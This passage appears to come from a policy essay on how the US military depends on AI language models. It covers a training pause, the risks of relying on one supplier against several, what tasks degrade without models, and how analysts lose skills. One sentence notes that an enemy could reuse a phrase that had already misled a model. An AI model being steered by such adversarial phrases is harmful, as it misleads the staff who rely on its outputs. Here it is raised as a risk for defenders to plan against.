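A delay would probably do the most harm in cyber work, because a model that finds a security flaw first gives its users time to repair or exploit it. In a court filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former senior officials argued that excluding Anthropic could cut the government off from advanced models such as Mythos. Their argument concerned a ban on one company, but it also applies to a pause that delays the next such model. The ban's actual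 effect is hard to measure. News reports said the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos by April, and a BBC source said Pentagon staff used it throughout the dispute.

A training pause would give testers time to look for rare errors in the model a headquarters uses, and their results would still apply because the model would not have changed in the meantime. Staff would also have longer to learn where the model fails. An enemy would have longer to learn this too, and could reuse a phrase that had already misled the model.

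The effect of a training pause on rivals depends on which developers it binds. An American pause would not bind Chinese developers, and nobody can recall weights that a company has already published. Chinese researchers built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama, for example, and could keep running it. But an American company can immediately cut off foreign users of a model it hosts, as Anthropic did when it closed the Iran-linked user's account. A pause that bound every developer would also stop improvements to openly available models. Each side would keep the models it had, which would favour whichever side was ahead at the time.

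### One supplier or several

Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. The migration supports his view. If Anthropic had been able to withdraw Claude from the classified networks in February, staff would have had no approved replacement during the opening strikes on Iran.

Using several suppliers protects a force much better against some failures than against others. Suppose each of three companies has a 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the causes are unrelated. The chance of losing all three that year is one in 8,000. The chance of losing at least one is about 14 per cent, so staff would deal with small disruptions more often than with a single supplier.

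If there is also a 2 per cent chance of an event that cuts off access to all three models, such as a new law or the failure of a platform they share, the chance of losing all of them rises to about 2 per cent, roughly 160 times the earlier figure. All three models on GenAI.mil come from American companies, so one American law could apply to all of them. Maven's users depend on Palantir whichever language model they use.

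A second model is a useful reserve only if staff have already tested it and adapted their prompts to it. Prompts that work well with Claude may produce poor summaries with Grok, and testers have to measure each model's errors separately. A headquarters could send a tenth of its routine work through the reserve model every week so that staff learn its faults before they have to rely on it.

### Working without the model

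The Pentagon replaced Claude with other language models, so the migration shows how hard it was to switch suppliers, but not how well staff would work without any model. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the United States could fight a war without AI, though it would be "less desirable". He estimated that traditional defence contractors supplied 98 per cent of the weapons used against Iran.

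The next table applies this to the tasks from earlier sections. All of it is inference, and the last column assumes that staff lose every language model but keep their other software.

| Task | Training pause | No language model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting vehicles in images | Carries on | Carries on |
| Matching phone numbers, places and times | Carries on | Carries on |
| Searching reports by meaning | Carries on | Degrades to searching for exact words |
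| Translating and summarising reports | Carries on, but may miss new slang | Slows to the pace of linguists and analysts |
| Drafting courses of action | Carries on | Slows, from seconds to perhaps 20 minutes |
| Running agents across several programs | Carries on | Stops |
| Approving strikes | Carries on | Carries on, with fewer or later files |

Summarising would probably suffer most. An analyst who needs three minutes to read a report would need three hours to read 60. She would have to choose which to read, as analysts did before they had language models, and commanders would wait longer for the one-page briefs that officials had used Claude to compile.

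She could do this only if her headquarters still had enough analysts. If the 18th Airborne Corps's small targeting cell lost all its software, it would have about 1 per cent of the staff of the 2003 cell it reportedly matched, however skilled its people were. Language models did not make that smaller staff possible, so losing them alone would do less damage. But any headquarters that cuts posts because of a language model takes the same kind of risk, because it can't recruit and train analysts in the week it loses the model.

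A headquarters may lose the ability to work without a model faster through staff turnover than through individuals forgetting their skills. If a third of the staff leave each year and their replacements learn the job with a model, after three years only about 30 per cent of the staff will have done the work without one. Nobody appears to have measured whether military analysts are losing these skills. The official who refuses to see products that staff have not run through AI told Vincent that the rule was partly meant to "force that learning", because using the tools is a different skill. Staff could equally be required to practise working without AI.

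A headquarters could switch off its language models for one day in each exercise and give staff the same kind of problem they solve on other days. The organisers would compare the time taken, the errors and the number of original reports staff opened. They should include a few newcomers who have never worked without a model and examine their results separately, because the staff average could hide how much they struggle even to find the reports.
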